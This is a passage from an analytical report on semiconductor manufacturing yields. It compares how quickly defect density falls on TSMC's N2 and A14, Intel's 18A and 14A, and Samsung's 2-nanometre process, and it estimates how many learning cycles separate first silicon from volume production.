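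### How solid are the ratios?

N2's reported yields, "above 50 percent" in April 2023 and "above 80 percent" in April 2024, are both lower bounds, so how far D0 fell over that year is uncertain. D0 fell 2.3-fold if the yield rose from 60 to 80 percent, and more than fourfold if it rose from 50 to 85 percent.

A14's yield was above 80 percent in April and "close to" 90 percent in July, so the real improvement was probably smaller than the rounded rise from 80 to 90 percent. The next table shows how much this could affect the headline figure. It also includes the negative binomial formula with α set to 2.

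| Assumed change in yield | Fall in D0, Poisson | Fall in D0, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| N2, 50% to 80% in a year | 3.1-fold | 3.5-fold |
| N2, 60% to 80% in a year | 2.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| N2, 50% to 85% in a year | 4.3-fold | 4.9-fold |
| A14, 80% to 90% in three months | 2.1-fold | 2.2-fold |
| A14, 83% to 88% in three months | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |

The rounding matters more than the choice of formula. For N2, a threefold fall in defects over a year works out to about 25 percent fewer each quarter, and the other cases give 19 to 30 percent under the Poisson formula. For A14, a rise in yield from 80 to 90 percent means 53 percent fewer defects in one quarter, but a rise from 83 to 88 percent means 31 percent fewer, which is only about as fast as N2's best rate. TSMC's figures therefore suggest, but don't prove, that A14 is improving faster than N2 did.

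Three months is also less than one full learning cycle. Unless TSMC used hot lots, the wafers measured for the July figure were probably already in the fab when it announced the April figure. Most of the improvement would then come from changes engineers had made earlier. A single quarter may not be typical, either.

The method also assumes that random defects cause all the failures. Suppose that systematic (recurring) faults alone would have limited N2's SRAM yield to 70 percent in 2023 and 95 percent in 2024. The random D0 would then have fallen only twofold, and the rest of the improvement would have come from fixing systematic faults. Such fixes are a normal part of early yield learning, so the threefold figure is still meaningful as a measure of the fall in all losses, counted as if they were all random defects.

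Repair is a more awkward problem. Memory arrays often include spare rows and columns that can replace faulty ones, and TSMC doesn't state in its announcements whether it measured the yields before or after repair. A repaired array can work despite several defects, so the simple formula doesn't apply to yields measured after repair.

### How far an 80 percent SRAM yield is from a finished process

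An SRAM yield of 80 or 90 percent probably implies a higher defect density than the D0 of 0.1 at which a 1 square centimetre chip yields 90 percent, because the SRAM array is much smaller. Its roughly 268 million memory cells, at about 0.02 square micrometres each, a typical size on recent nodes, cover about 5 square millimetres. The circuits around them might bring the total to 7 square millimetres, or 0.07 square centimetres.

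On a chip that small, a process with the same D0 as N7 in volume production would yield more than 99 percent. An 80 percent yield implies a D0 of about 3, and 90 percent implies about 1.5, which is still roughly 17 times N7's.

These values are rough and probably exaggerate the gap. SRAM packs its transistors more tightly than most of a processor, so smaller particles can cause failures. If TSMC measures yield before repair, one weak cell out of 268 million fails the whole array. A product's D0 and an SRAM array's D0 may therefore differ on the same wafer. But even if the true gap is several times smaller, N2 still needed a lot of yield learning after April 2024, when its SRAM yield was already above 80 percent.

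Tom's Hardware also notes that a high SRAM yield shows a low enough defect density on a very repetitive structure but doesn't directly represent the yield of a commercial processor. A processor has many different circuit patterns, each of which can fail in its own way, and it also has to run at the promised speed. In April 2024, N2's transistors had passed 90 percent of their target performance, but TSMC did not claim that they had reached the target. Slow transistors might make a processor unsellable even if a memory array built from them works well. Engineers had to close this gap while reducing defects, and a change that makes transistors faster can introduce new defects.

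### Why A14 is ahead of where N2 was

N2 passed an 80 percent SRAM yield at least 18 to 20 months before volume production. A14 did so 27 to 32 months before its planned start of volume production, which puts it 7 to 14 months ahead of N2. About two and a half years before volume production, N2's SRAM yield was above 50 percent and A14's was above 80 percent. If the true yields were close to these lower bounds, A14 had about a third as many defects per array as N2.

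The arrays differ slightly in size. One reader of the Tom's Hardware article estimated that SRAM is at least 13 percent denser at A14 than at N2. If so, A14's array is smaller, and its D0 per square centimetre is about 13 percent higher than N2's at the same yield, which is small compared with a threefold difference.

But A14's lead depends on its production date, and TSMC may have left more time before production. When the company announced A14 in April 2025, it planned production for 2028 and already described the yield as ahead of schedule, according to the press release reproduced in AnySilicon's *TSMC Unveils Next-Generation A14 Process at North America Technology Symposium*. In July 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reported that risk production was planned for 2027 and volume production for 2028. Wei repeated both dates in October. Despite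 good yield results, TSMC did not move the start of production to an earlier year in the year and a half after the announcement.

To launch A14, TSMC needs finished customer designs and a factory as well as good yield. Tom's Hardware suggests that A14 could start early if customers finish their designs in time, and Wei has said those designs are also ahead of schedule. ComputerBase reports that TSMC is building a new factory, Fab 25, for A14, and that the first phases will cost nearly $50 billion. If the factory determines the launch date, faster yield learning would mean fewer defects at launch but not an earlier launch. The same could be true for a newcomer whose fab was still under construction.

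Counting the months before production also doesn't show when work on each node started. TSMC has not disclosed when either node first produced a working SRAM array. In a review of its 2025 research, TSMC lists yield learning among the year's work on A14, so its engineers had been working on A14's yield for some time by April 2026. Part of A14's lead could therefore come from an earlier start rather than from more productive learning cycles.

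### What A14 inherits from N2

Tom's Hardware attributes A14's progress at least partly to experience with N2's transistor. In the older FinFET design, the gate that switches the transistor wraps around three sides of an upright silicon fin. In N2's nanosheet transistor, the gate surrounds each of the thin, stacked horizontal sheets that carry the current. To make a nanosheet transistor, engineers grow alternating layers of two materials, etch one away without damaging the other, and fill the narrow gaps with the gate. FinFETs don't require this process, so TSMC had little production experience with it in 2023.

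A14 uses a second generation of N2's transistor. Engineers should be able to reuse much of what they learned during N2's learning cycles about growing, etching and filling the layers, including which machines drift and which faults to look for.

But TSMC calls A14 a full-node leap from N2 and expects it to fit about 20 percent more transistors into the same area of a typical chip. Smaller features leave less room for error, and new patterns cause systematic losses that nobody could have found on N2. TSMC's figures can't show how much of A14's lead comes from what it inherited from N2, because TSMC changed the transistor, the dimensions and the schedule all at once.

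The April 2025 chart gives a reason to doubt that inheritance explains everything. N3, TSMC's last FinFET node, could draw on years of experience, yet N2 had a similar or lower D0 at the same stage despite its new transistor. N3 may have had unusual problems. One Tom's Hardware reader blamed TSMC for shrinking the memory cells too aggressively in N3's first version. A new transistor may also slow progress mainly at the beginning. N2 was well behind A14 two and a half years before production, but had caught up with FinFET nodes by two quarters before production.

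A16 could be a cleaner test than A14 because it inherits more from N2. It keeps N2's process technology and design rules, and its one big change is to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. *TSMC 2025 Technical Symposium Briefing* (Nenni, 2025) reported that in April 2025 TSMC had A16 on track for production in the second half of 2026. Its current status is unclear. In comments on the Tom's Hardware article about A14, one reader recalled a report that A16 had slipped to 2027, while another cited a conference abstract that still gave the fourth quarter of 2026. If it has slipped, the back-side wiring is the most obvious explanation, although a lack of customers ready to use it could also delay production.

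TSMC is repeating this order with A14. The first version has its power wiring on the front. In April, TSMC (2026) announced two more versions for 2029: A12, which moves the power wiring to the back, and A13, which takes up 6 percent less area. Adding one large change at a time makes failures easier to trace, since engineers can suspect the new part first. A company entering at the leading edge has no earlier node of its own to build on. Even if it licenses a process, as Rapidus did from IBM, its engineers have to get the transistor, the wiring and the machines working together for the first time.

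## What do Intel's and Samsung's figures show?

For several generations, Intel published fairly detailed evidence of how fast its defects fell. *Silicon Technology Leadership for the Mobility Era* (Bohr, 2012) plots the defect density (D0) of Intel's 32- and 22-nanometre nodes on a labelled scale from 0.1 to 10 per square centimetre. The 22-nanometre curve follows the 32-nanometre curve about two years later. Intel also introduced the nodes two years apart, so it apparently took about as long to reduce defects on one as on the other.

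Earlier nodes had gone at least as well. *The State of Process Development at Intel*, Chip History's introduction to a video interview with Bohr, says that Intel's 45-nanometre process ramped twice as fast in its first year as the 65-nanometre process had, and had the lowest defect densities of any Intel process to that date. Intel later wrote that the 32-nanometre yield curve mirrored the 45-nanometre one. Intel kept up this pace even though it changed the gate materials at 45 nanometres and moved to a new transistor, an early FinFET, at 22. A new transistor therefore doesn't have to slow yield learning much, which fits TSMC's experience with N2.

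Intel's 14-nanometre process did not follow this pattern. Fox News reported that a chart Intel's William Holt showed to analysts had yield starting much lower than usual, then falling for several months before engineers began to control the defects. Intel had already delayed the node by three months. A learning cycle can evidently leave a process worse than before, so a schedule that assumes every cycle will bring improvement is optimistic.

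AnandTech's *Intel's 14nm Technology in Detail* reported that by the time 14-nanometre chips were in production in 2014, yields were high enough for volume production but still lower than 22-nanometre yields had been at the same stage. SemiAccurate complained that Intel's chart comparing the two nodes had no numbers on its vertical axis, that part of the 14-nanometre line was a projection, and that Intel had left out the older nodes it normally included. Fox Business' *Digging Into Intel Corp.'s 14-Nanometer Yield Claims* pointed out that Intel was showing yields rather than defect densities, so a small first chip could make a new node seem to have fewer defects than it does.

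Intel's next node, at 10 nanometres, reached volume production in 2019, about three years later than first planned.

### 18A from 2024 to 2026

*Continued Momentum for Intel 18A* (Sell, 2024), published in September 2024, put 18A's defect density (D0) below 0.40. Sell, an Intel vice president of technology development, was explaining why Intel would move engineers off 20A, the node before 18A. Intel had expected to learn about yield on 20A first, but he argued that 18A's defect density was already low enough to justify the switch. He therefore had a reason to present 18A favourably.

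20A was Intel's first process to combine gate-all-around transistors, which are similar to N2's nanosheets, with power wiring on the back of the wafer. 18A uses both, and Sell says the work on 20A informed it. Some of the learning behind 18A therefore happened on 20A wafers, and a count that starts with 18A's first silicon would not include it.

Sell also wrote that 18A was "yielding well", but Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive six months later, has since said that yields were quite bad when he arrived (快科技's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期*, 2026). John Pitzer, who runs investor relations at Intel, said that Tan was also unhappy that progress was "sort of erratic" (Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*).

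According to TrendForce's *Intel Says 18A May Reach Strong Margins by 2027* (2026), Zinsner later said one reason for the trouble was that Intel had been trying to improve performance and yield at the same time in early 2025. Intel then stabilised performance before turning to yield. Separating the two makes failures easier to trace, much as TSMC does by adding one large change at a time. Zinsner added that sharing more manufacturing data with suppliers had made a dramatic difference.

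In November 2025, Pitzer said that yield on a new ramp improves by about 7 percent a month on average across the industry, and that Panther Lake, Intel's first 18A laptop processor, was now on that curve. TrendForce's *Intel’s Two-Front Push* (2025) takes the 7 percent figure from the same remarks, so it is not independent confirmation. Zuhair's *Intel’s ‘Highly-Anticipated’ 18A Node Achieves Record-Low Defect Density* reports that Intel also claimed around this time that 18A's defect density was at an all-time low. If the claim only compares 18A with its own past, it provides very little information, because almost every new measurement is a record while defects are falling.

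During 2026 Intel mostly described yields relative to its own plans. In January Tan and Zinsner said yields were in line with those plans but still below where Tan wanted them. Intel reported that yields were ahead of internal projections in April and still ahead in July, when 18A output was about 25 percent above target. Outsiders don't know the targets, so these statements suggest that yields were improving but don't show how high they were.

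The October results are no more precise. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the gains were reaching individual products and the foundry business, which makes the chips, at different speeds. The foundry lost $1.9 billion, slightly less than the $2.1 billion it lost in the previous quarter. Intel's overall gross margin rose to 43 percent from 38.2 percent a year earlier, but the company expected it to fall to 37.1 percent in the fourth quarter (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026). As at TSMC, margins are a poor guide to yield during a ramp. In April, Tan and Zinsner had attributed an expected dip in margin partly to the growing share of 18A chips, which were still expensive to make.

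Tan reportedly said at a conference in Austin on 18 November 2026 that 18A yields had reached 70 percent, the first percentage attributed to him (Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). A few days later, TechPowerUp's *Intel Lands an Unnamed External Customer for Its 18A-P Node* called the figure unconfirmed because it came from people in the audience. DIGITIMES's *陳立武：英特爾18A良率達70% 導入14A後英特爾有信心超趕AMD* (2026) then reported it without saying it was unconfirmed.

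As 快科技 notes, Tan did not specify which chips the 70 percent includes. It could be chips that pass basic electrical tests, chips that also meet their speed and power targets, or chips that Intel can sell. The industry usually uses the first definition, and if Tan did too, the saleable share would be lower.

### Do the 18A figures fit together?

"7 percent a month" most naturally means that each wafer carries 7 percent more good chips than a wafer made a month earlier. After a year at that rate, a wafer would carry 1.07¹², or 2.25, times as many good chips. Yield cannot exceed 100 percent, so a process that improves this way for a year must start with a yield of 44 percent or lower.

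Tan's figure came almost exactly a year after Pitzer's remarks. If 18A stayed on the 7 percent curve for that year and reached 70 percent, its yield was 31 percent when Pitzer spoke. Pitzer said the predictable path had begun seven or eight months earlier. If the curve goes back to March 2025, when Tan arrived, the yield then was 18 percent.

Pitzer might have meant something else by 7 percent, so the table works backwards from 70 percent under three readings.

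| What improves by 7 each month | Yield in March 2025 | Yield in November 2025 | Yield in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chips per wafer rise by 7 percent | 18% | 31% | 70% |
| Defects per chip fall by 7 percent | 22% | 43% | 70% |
| Yield rises by 7 percentage points | impossible | impossible | 70% |

A gain of 7 percentage points a month would add 84 points in twelve months, more than the final yield. This reading is possible only if the gains slowed sharply soon after Pitzer spoke, which would be odd given that Intel kept reporting yields ahead of plan. Under the other two readings, the yield in November 2025 was between about 30 and 45 percent.

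These yields are hard to reconcile with Sell's D0. Intel makes only one part of Panther Lake, the compute tile, on 18A. If the tile covers about 114 square millimetres (an assumption, since Sell gave no chip size), the Poisson formula gives the yield that a D0 of 0.40 would allow:

Y = exp(−1.14 × 0.40) = 63%

The exact area matters little, since a tile of 100 square millimetres would yield 67 percent and one of 130 would yield 59 percent. The negative binomial formula with α at 2 gives 66 percent for the assumed size. Sell wrote that D0 was *below* 0.40, so the yield should have been higher than these figures. Yet the 7 percent curve implies that the yield 14 months later was at most 44 percent.

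Intel's costs are another way to check the 7 percent figure. The cost of the main Panther Lake version fell by roughly half between January and July 2026. Six months of improvement at 7 percent a month would give 50 percent more good chips per wafer, which would cut the cost per chip by a third if wafers cost the same. Wafers would also have to become about 25 percent cheaper to explain the rest of the drop. This is plausible, because higher output spreads the fab's fixed costs over more wafers, and Tan and Zinsner reported that 18A output rose by more than 50 percent in the second quarter alone.

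If the yield had already been 63 percent in January, even reaching 70 percent by July would have cut the cost per chip by only 10 percent. Wafers would have had to become about 45 percent cheaper to explain the rest of the fall in cost. A low yield at the start of 2026 therefore fits the cost figures better, although a steep fall in wafer costs remains possible.

### Why 18A yielded less than its defect density allowed

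If D0 was still 0.40 in November 2025 and the yield was 31 percent, about half of the chips without random defects must have failed for other reasons. The most likely reasons are systematic and parametric losses, which a strict D0 excludes.

Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* lists several more specific sources of loss. Chips can differ between the centre and edge of a wafer, and whole wafers can differ even after the same production flow. Some chips meet their specifications but then fail when the manufacturer runs them hot to find weak ones. Packaging, which joins the tile to the rest of the processor, can ruin more.

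The article reports a claim by BlueFin Research Partners, which sells research to investors, that Intel had solved the variation between wafers by July 2026. The claim is unofficial, but it fits Pitzer's description of erratic progress. When the same process flow produces both good and bad wafers, the average jumps from lot to lot, and engineers struggle to tell whether a change helped. The claim also fits Zinsner's account, because if transistor performance needed stabilising in early 2025, some working chips were probably missing their performance targets.

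A second possibility is that D0 rose after September 2024. Sell's figure describes the process at that time, and Intel kept changing the process to improve performance. Changes that speed up transistors can introduce new defects, and Intel's yields had worsened for months before, on its 14-nanometre process. Intel has also been ramping 18A at both its development fab in Oregon and a new fab in Arizona, where new machines and less experienced staff could have made the first wafers worse than the development wafers.

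Sell's D0 and Pitzer's yields may also have measured different things. The D0 could come from a test chip with a simple, repetitive pattern, or Intel may have excluded faults that engineers had already traced and expected to fix. The ITRS roadmap likewise gave two D0s for one chip.

Intel has published too little to distinguish between these explanations, and all three may be partly right. Systematic and parametric losses have the most support because Intel's executives describe a problem with performance and consistency. In any case, a D0 below 0.40 more than a year before the first products did not mean the process was nearly finished.

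### How fast 18A is improving

If the 70 percent yield is for a tile of 114 square millimetres and every failed chip is attributed to a defect, the overall D0 is about 0.31. The same tile would yield 90 percent at the D0 that TSMC's N7 reached nine months into volume production. Intel started volume production of Panther Lake in the second half of 2025, and about a year later 18A was apparently still losing three times as many chips as it would at N7's D0. Part of the difference may be that the two companies' figures include different types of loss. Even at N7's D0, systematic and parametric losses of 22 percent would reduce the yield from 90 to 70 percent.

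Intel's and TSMC's rates of improvement look much more alike. A rise in yield from 31 to 70 percent in a year means 3.3 times fewer defects per chip, or about 26 percent fewer each quarter. If Pitzer meant that defects fell by 7 percent a month, they fell by 20 percent each quarter. Judging by its SRAM yields, TSMC's N2 improved by 19 to 30 percent a quarter between April 2023 and April 2024. However, TSMC did this work about two years before volume production, while Intel did it after it had started selling chips.

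The comparison is imperfect because Intel's starting yield is an inference from the 7 percent figure, and N2's yields are for a small memory array at an earlier stage, when large systematic faults may have been easier to find. Still, it suggests that the date when volume production begins is a poor measure of how well a company learns.

Intel cannot keep raising its yield by 7 percent a month for long, because at that rate it would go from 70 percent to 100 percent in a little over five months. Under the Poisson formula, each 7 percent gain requires removing about 0.068 defects per chip. That was 6 percent of the remaining defects when the yield was 31 percent, but it is 19 percent of them at 70 percent. Each month engineers would have to remove a larger share of the remaining defects, and this gets harder because they usually fix the largest problems first.

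A more realistic forecast is that defects fall by a steady percentage each quarter. At 20 to 26 percent a quarter, overall D0 would drop from 0.31 to 0.1 in about four to five quarters, which would be late 2027 or early 2028. Intel had planned to reach yields that support strong margins at about the same time, by the end of 2027. In June 2026 Zinsner said the company was ahead of that schedule.

### 14A

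Intel's next full node, 14A, is improving faster than 18A did. In August 2026 Zinsner told an investor conference that 14A's defect density was falling faster than planned and faster than on any previous node. He then added that "we have not seen this performance since 22nm" (Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*), which is a slightly weaker claim because it allows that 22 nanometres may have improved as fast.

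The comparison with 22 nanometres is more useful than Intel's repeated statements that 14A is ahead of 18A. Because 18A had serious yield problems, 14A could be ahead of it and still yield poorly, whereas 22 nanometres had the fewest defects of any Intel process when the company moved to 14 nanometres.

Tom's Hardware gives two reasons for caution. 14A may have started with more defects than 22 nanometres, so even after a fast fall it may not have as few as 22 nanometres had two years before production. Inspection machines have also improved over 16 years, so Intel may now count flaws that it previously missed or ignored. A change in counting could distort the comparison in either direction.

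14A's progress could come partly from what Intel learned on 18A. Pitzer noted that 18A introduced gate-all-around transistors and back-side power together, while 14A uses a second generation of both. TSMC's A14 likewise reuses N2's type of transistor and is also ahead of its predecessor. In January 2026, Tan and Zinsner said Intel had also simplified 14A's process flow to speed up improvements in yield and performance. A simpler flow may also move wafers through the fab faster.

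TrendForce (2026) reports that the Chinese technology outlet ijiwei thinks 14A inherits less from 18A. ijiwei counts 14A's transistor and power wiring as new technologies, along with High-NA EUV, a form of lithography that can print finer patterns. It argues that since 14A is more complex than 18A, the faster fall in defects suggests that Intel has become better at managing its learning. Both explanations could be true, but Intel's statements don't show how much each contributed, because Intel changed the process, the design and its own management between the two nodes.

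Press reports have also given a D0 of 0.5 for 14A, but the figure has no clear origin and deserves little weight. Intel gave no defect density for 14A in its prepared remarks in July 2026. It did say that it had just completed version 0.5 of the 14A design kit, so the reports may have mistaken the version number for a defect density. If the figure were right, 14A would be in good shape for a node that Intel plans to ramp in 2028, because 18A's defect density was only slightly lower in September 2024, about a year before its own ramp.

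18A's history is a reason to be cautious about any such number. TrendForce cites ijiwei's view that the defect curve is a leading indicator and that the real tests will come with risk production, which Intel plans for the second half of 2027. By then Intel will be making real products on 14A, and their yields will reflect parametric losses.

### Samsung's 2-nanometre yields

Samsung has been making 2-nanometre chips in volume since 2025, but there seems to be no public defect curve for the node to compare with Intel's or TSMC's. The available numbers are press estimates of yield, which Samsung has not confirmed.

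Estimates of Samsung's 2nm yield from earlier in 2025 were around 40 percent. In November, the Korean newspaper Chosun Daily put it at 55 to 60 percent, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Hits 55–60% 2nm Yields* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* reports that the yield was still near 55 percent in April 2026, too low for Samsung to run the node profitably, and notes that estimates vary between sources.

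Taken at face value, these figures mean that Samsung's yield did not improve over five months. On Pitzer's industry-average curve, a yield of 55 to 60 percent would have risen to between 77 and 84 percent in that time. Samsung may have stalled, but the estimates could also be for different chips or include different losses. A disagreement of a few percentage points between sources could hide several months of slow improvement.

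Some indirect evidence also points to low yields. Samsung makes its own Exynos 2600 phone processor on the node, but Tom's Hardware reports that yields limit the chip to between a quarter and a third of Galaxy S26 phones. Samsung has also reportedly cut its price to around $20,000 per wafer, about a third less than TSMC charges. At a 55 percent yield, a customer who pays by the wafer would get a lower price per working chip from Samsung only if TSMC's yield on the same chip were below about 82 percent.

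Samsung's record also suggests that experience from one node may only partly carry over to the next. Samsung introduced gate-all-around transistors at 3 nanometres, one node earlier than TSMC, and industry sources told Chosun Daily that this gave it broad hands-on experience. If the yield estimates are roughly right, its 2-nanometre process still had yield problems despite this head start. Samsung now plans to spend three more years refining its 2-nanometre family, and it has moved mass production at 1.4 nanometres from 2027 to 2029.

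### Percentages without a chip size

Samsung's 55 percent and Intel's 70 percent do not show which company is ahead unless the chip sizes are also known. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, objected to this kind of comparison in December 2024, after reports that TSMC's N2 had passed 60 percent in trial production. He wrote that anyone who judges a process by percentage yield without defining the chip size "doesn't understand semiconductor yield" (TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%*). Gelsinger had just left Intel and was defending 18A against rumours of yields below 10 percent, but he was right about chip size.

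Samsung's 55 percent yield could come from a process that still needs a lot of work or from one that is essentially finished, depending on the size of the chip. Under the Poisson formula, a 55 percent yield means an average of 0.60 defects per chip. If the chip covers 1 square centimetre, roughly the size of a phone processor, D0 is 0.60 defects per square centimetre. For a large AI processor covering 8 square centimetres, D0 is 0.075, which is lower than N7's was nine months into volume production.

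Samsung's first 2-nanometre product is a phone processor, so the smaller chip size is the better guess. An AI developer would find it more useful to estimate the yield of a large chip from that of a small one. A process that yields 55 percent on a chip of 1 square centimetre would yield less than 1 percent on one of 8 square centimetres under the Poisson formula, or about 7 percent under the negative binomial formula with α at 2. A customer who applied the 55 percent figure to large AI chips could overestimate the yield by a factor of eight or more, not counting any defective chips that spare blocks make usable.

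The missing chip size could also explain why rumours about 18A seem to contradict Intel. In July 2026, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) repeated a report that 18A's yield had reached 85 percent, four months before Tan gave 70 percent. The number came from a research note by the investment bank KeyBanc and reached TechNews through two social media users and another website, so it may be wrong. But at an overall D0 of 0.31, a chip of about 52 square millimetres would yield 85 percent, so both figures could be right if the bank meant a chip less than half the size of the Panther Lake tile.

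The rumour of yields below 10 percent in 2024 is harder to reconcile with a D0 of 0.40. At that defect density, a chip would need to cover more than 5.7 square centimetres to yield so little, about five times the assumed area of the Panther Lake tile. Gelsinger called the rumour false. It could still have been true of some early wafers if most of the losses were systematic or parametric, since Sell's D0 might not have included them.

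Rates of improvement depend on chip size too. Suppose engineers remove enough defects in a month to raise the yield of the assumed tile by 7 percent. The same work would remove twice as many defects from a chip twice as large, so its yield would rise by about 14 percent. The yield of an 8-square-centimetre chip, about seven times the size of the tile, would rise by about 61 percent. Pitzer's industry average of 7 percent a month is therefore incomplete without a chip size, and a company could appear to learn faster than its rivals by making larger chips.

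## How many cycles separate first silicon from volume yield?

No chipmaker publishes the number of learning cycles a node took, so outsiders have to infer it from engineers' recollections, the time the node spent in development, or how far its defects fell. For a current node, this evidence suggests about 8 to 12 full-flow cycles between first silicon and volume production, though it is too loose to rule out 6 or 18.

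### Engineers' counts

The most direct evidence is from Chiang, who told the Computer History Museum that a generation took roughly six learning cycles to develop, besides some short loops. He recalled giving this figure around the time of the 130-nanometre node, when he sat on the board of Sematech, an American research consortium of chipmakers. Other board members had asked how TSMC could develop a generation in a year or a year and a half when their companies all took two years. Chiang replied that they needed about the same number of cycles, but TSMC ran its development wafers through the fab in three shifts a day, while they ran theirs in one.

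Six cycles in 12 to 18 months is one every two to three months. If TSMC's rivals also needed six cycles, each of their cycles took four months, so TSMC was 1.3 to 2 times as fast. Chiang conceded that a threefold advantage was a little exaggerated because night shifts are not very effective.

His count only roughly covers the period from first silicon to volume production. It starts with simulation and the first experimental wafers, so one or two of the six cycles may have come before any test circuit worked. It ends when the generation was complete, which probably means when TSMC handed it over to manufacturing. On the 180-nanometre node, engineers still had to replace a faulty insulating film after that point. The process was also much simpler than today's. The 2001 ITRS roadmap assumed 25 mask layers at 130 nanometres, less than a third as many as N5 has.

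Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor Process Development* gives a higher estimate for processes with FinFET transistors, at 8 to 12 "turns of silicon learning" to get a fab ready for production. Each turn takes about three months, two to process the wafers and one to analyse them and change the process. All the turns together take two to three years and, at $45 million to $50 million each, cost $360 million to $600 million. The article may overstate the count, because it promotes simulation software that Coventor sells as a way to avoid some of these turns.

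In Semiconductor Engineering's *Faster Time To Yield*, Coventor's chief executive said it may take four years before a product reaches the market. Short loops traditionally took one to three months, while test chips might come out only once a year. That would make about four test chips per node, which is compatible with 8 to 12 cycles because engineers can run several rounds of wafers on the same masks while they change temperatures, etch times and materials. Counting only new test chips, each of which needs a new design and new masks, would give a much lower number for the same work.

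### Cycles per year in the industry roadmap

The ITRS figures for how many cycles a fab should complete in a year are industry targets, not measurements. The 2001 edition assumed one day per mask layer, so a 25-layer process took 25 days and a fab could complete 14.6 cycles a year. A second calculation assumed that a new fault appeared every month and took 12.5 days to trace and fix. Twelve faults took 150 days, which left time for 8.6 cycles.

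Chiang's account of the same node implies only four to six cycles a year. Part of the gap is because ITRS was describing the climb from 30 to 80 percent yield, when a process already works fairly well. A day per layer was also optimistic for a process still in development.

Two years later, the ITRS assumed 1.5 days per layer and 8.4 cycles a year, with the number of cycles falling to 7.0 by 2008. Its target was to trace each new fault within one cycle time. At that rate, tracing four faults a year, one after another, would leave 4.4 cycles in 2003 and 3.0 in 2008. The roadmap warned that the industry could not repeat its historic yield ramps with fewer cycles at each node, and called for ways to shorten the cycles.

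A present-day cycle of 120 days fits into a year three times, and tracing four faults in a row at one cycle each would take 480 days. A modern fab therefore has to trace several faults at once, trace them faster, or spend more than a year on the ramp.

ITRS assumed that yield took exactly one year to climb from 30 to 80 percent, so its figures for learning cycles per year are also the number of cycles in that climb. In the 2003 edition, that means 3 to 8 cycles to reduce defects roughly sevenfold. This range excludes the cycles between first silicon and 30 percent yield.

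In 2005 the ITRS stopped counting cycles and counted wafers instead. It assumed that a third of the 543 processing steps were critical, and that engineers would use one 25-wafer lot to tune each of them. That gives 4,525 wafers to reach a 30 percent yield. Getting to 70 percent would take another lot for each of two-thirds of the steps, and getting to 85 percent would take another lot for every step. The total is 27,150 wafers, or 1,086 lots.

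The number of lots measures the total work but not how much of it must be done in sequence, since a fab can run many lots in parallel. Spread over ten cycles, the total is about 109 lots per cycle, roughly what a line starting one lot a day processes in 120 days.

### Elapsed time on N2

N2 provides a more recent check. TSMC reported an SRAM yield above 50 percent in April 2023 and began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, up to 974 days (32 months) later. The table divides those 974 days by each of the three cycle times that Rapidus presented in 2025 to show how many cycles would fit end to end (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*).

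| Cycle time | Cycles in 32 months |
|---|---|
| 120 days (typical fab) | 8 |
| 50 days (Rapidus's target for standard lots) | 19 |
| 15 days (Rapidus's target for hot lots) | 65 |

Nobody has shown a complete 2-nanometre flow in 15 days, so 65 cycles is a theoretical limit. Nineteen is more plausible, because Koike thinks a conventional fab can finish a super hot lot in 50 days, and TSMC may have used such lots for its most urgent experiments.

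Even the lowest of these numbers probably overstates how many cycles TSMC completed, because it leaves no time for testing and diagnosis. Adding one month for them, as in Semiconductor Engineering's three-month turns, makes each cycle 150 days and reduces the count from 8 to between 6 and 7. If finding the cause of failures takes as long as making the wafers, each cycle lasts 240 days and the count falls to 4.

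Some of the 32 months also went to testing finished chips, completing customers' designs and equipping TSMC's factories. According to TSMC's *Logic*, a page of research abstracts, N2 passed a 1,000-hour operating-life test, which takes six weeks.

The time between milestones can overstate how many learning cycles a process needs. After passing an 80 percent SRAM yield, A14, TSMC's next full node after N2, had room for 7 or 8 cycles of 120 days before its planned production date, while N2 had room for only about 5. The extra time seems to be slack in A14's schedule, since A14 probably doesn't need more cycles than N2 did to reach volume yield.

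The 32 months also leave out every cycle before April 2023. TSMC hasn't disclosed when N2's first SRAM array worked, but its rate of improvement allows a guess. If 1 percent of arrays worked at first silicon, the Poisson formula gives an average of 4.6 defects per array, compared with 0.69 at a yield of 50 percent. N2's defects fell about threefold in the year after April 2023. At that pace, the earlier fall from 4.6 to 0.69 would have taken about 20 months. It may have been quicker, since the first faults are often large and relatively easy to find.

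With those 20 months included, N2 took a little over four years from first silicon to volume production, close to the four years that Coventor's chief executive gave. About ten cycles of 150 days fit in four years.

### The fall in defect density

The number of cycles must also be consistent with how much the process improved. Estimating that improvement for N2 requires the area of its SRAM test chip. TSMC's abstract gives a density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre. Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* reports 38.1 for a 580-kilobit block with cells of 0.021 square micrometres. That density and cell size are consistent if cells fill 84 percent of the block and the circuits that read and write them fill the rest.

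At that density, 256 megabits cover 6.7 square millimetres, or 0.067 square centimetres. A 50 percent yield then gives:

D0 = −ln(0.5) ÷ 0.067 ≈ 10 defects per square centimetre

The true array was probably somewhat larger, because it would need about 450 such blocks, plus wiring between them. TSMC also tested a version with high-current cells, which are usually bigger. An array 20 percent larger would lower the estimate to 8.6.

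TSMC hasn't published N2's D0 in volume production. If N2 ended up near 0.1, as N7 and N5 did, the fall was about a hundredfold. When n cycles each remove the same share of the remaining defects, that share is:

Share removed = 1 − (final D0 ÷ starting D0)^(1/n)

| Number of cycles | Share of remaining defects each cycle removes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 54% |
| 8 | 44% |
| 12 | 32% |
| 16 | 25% |

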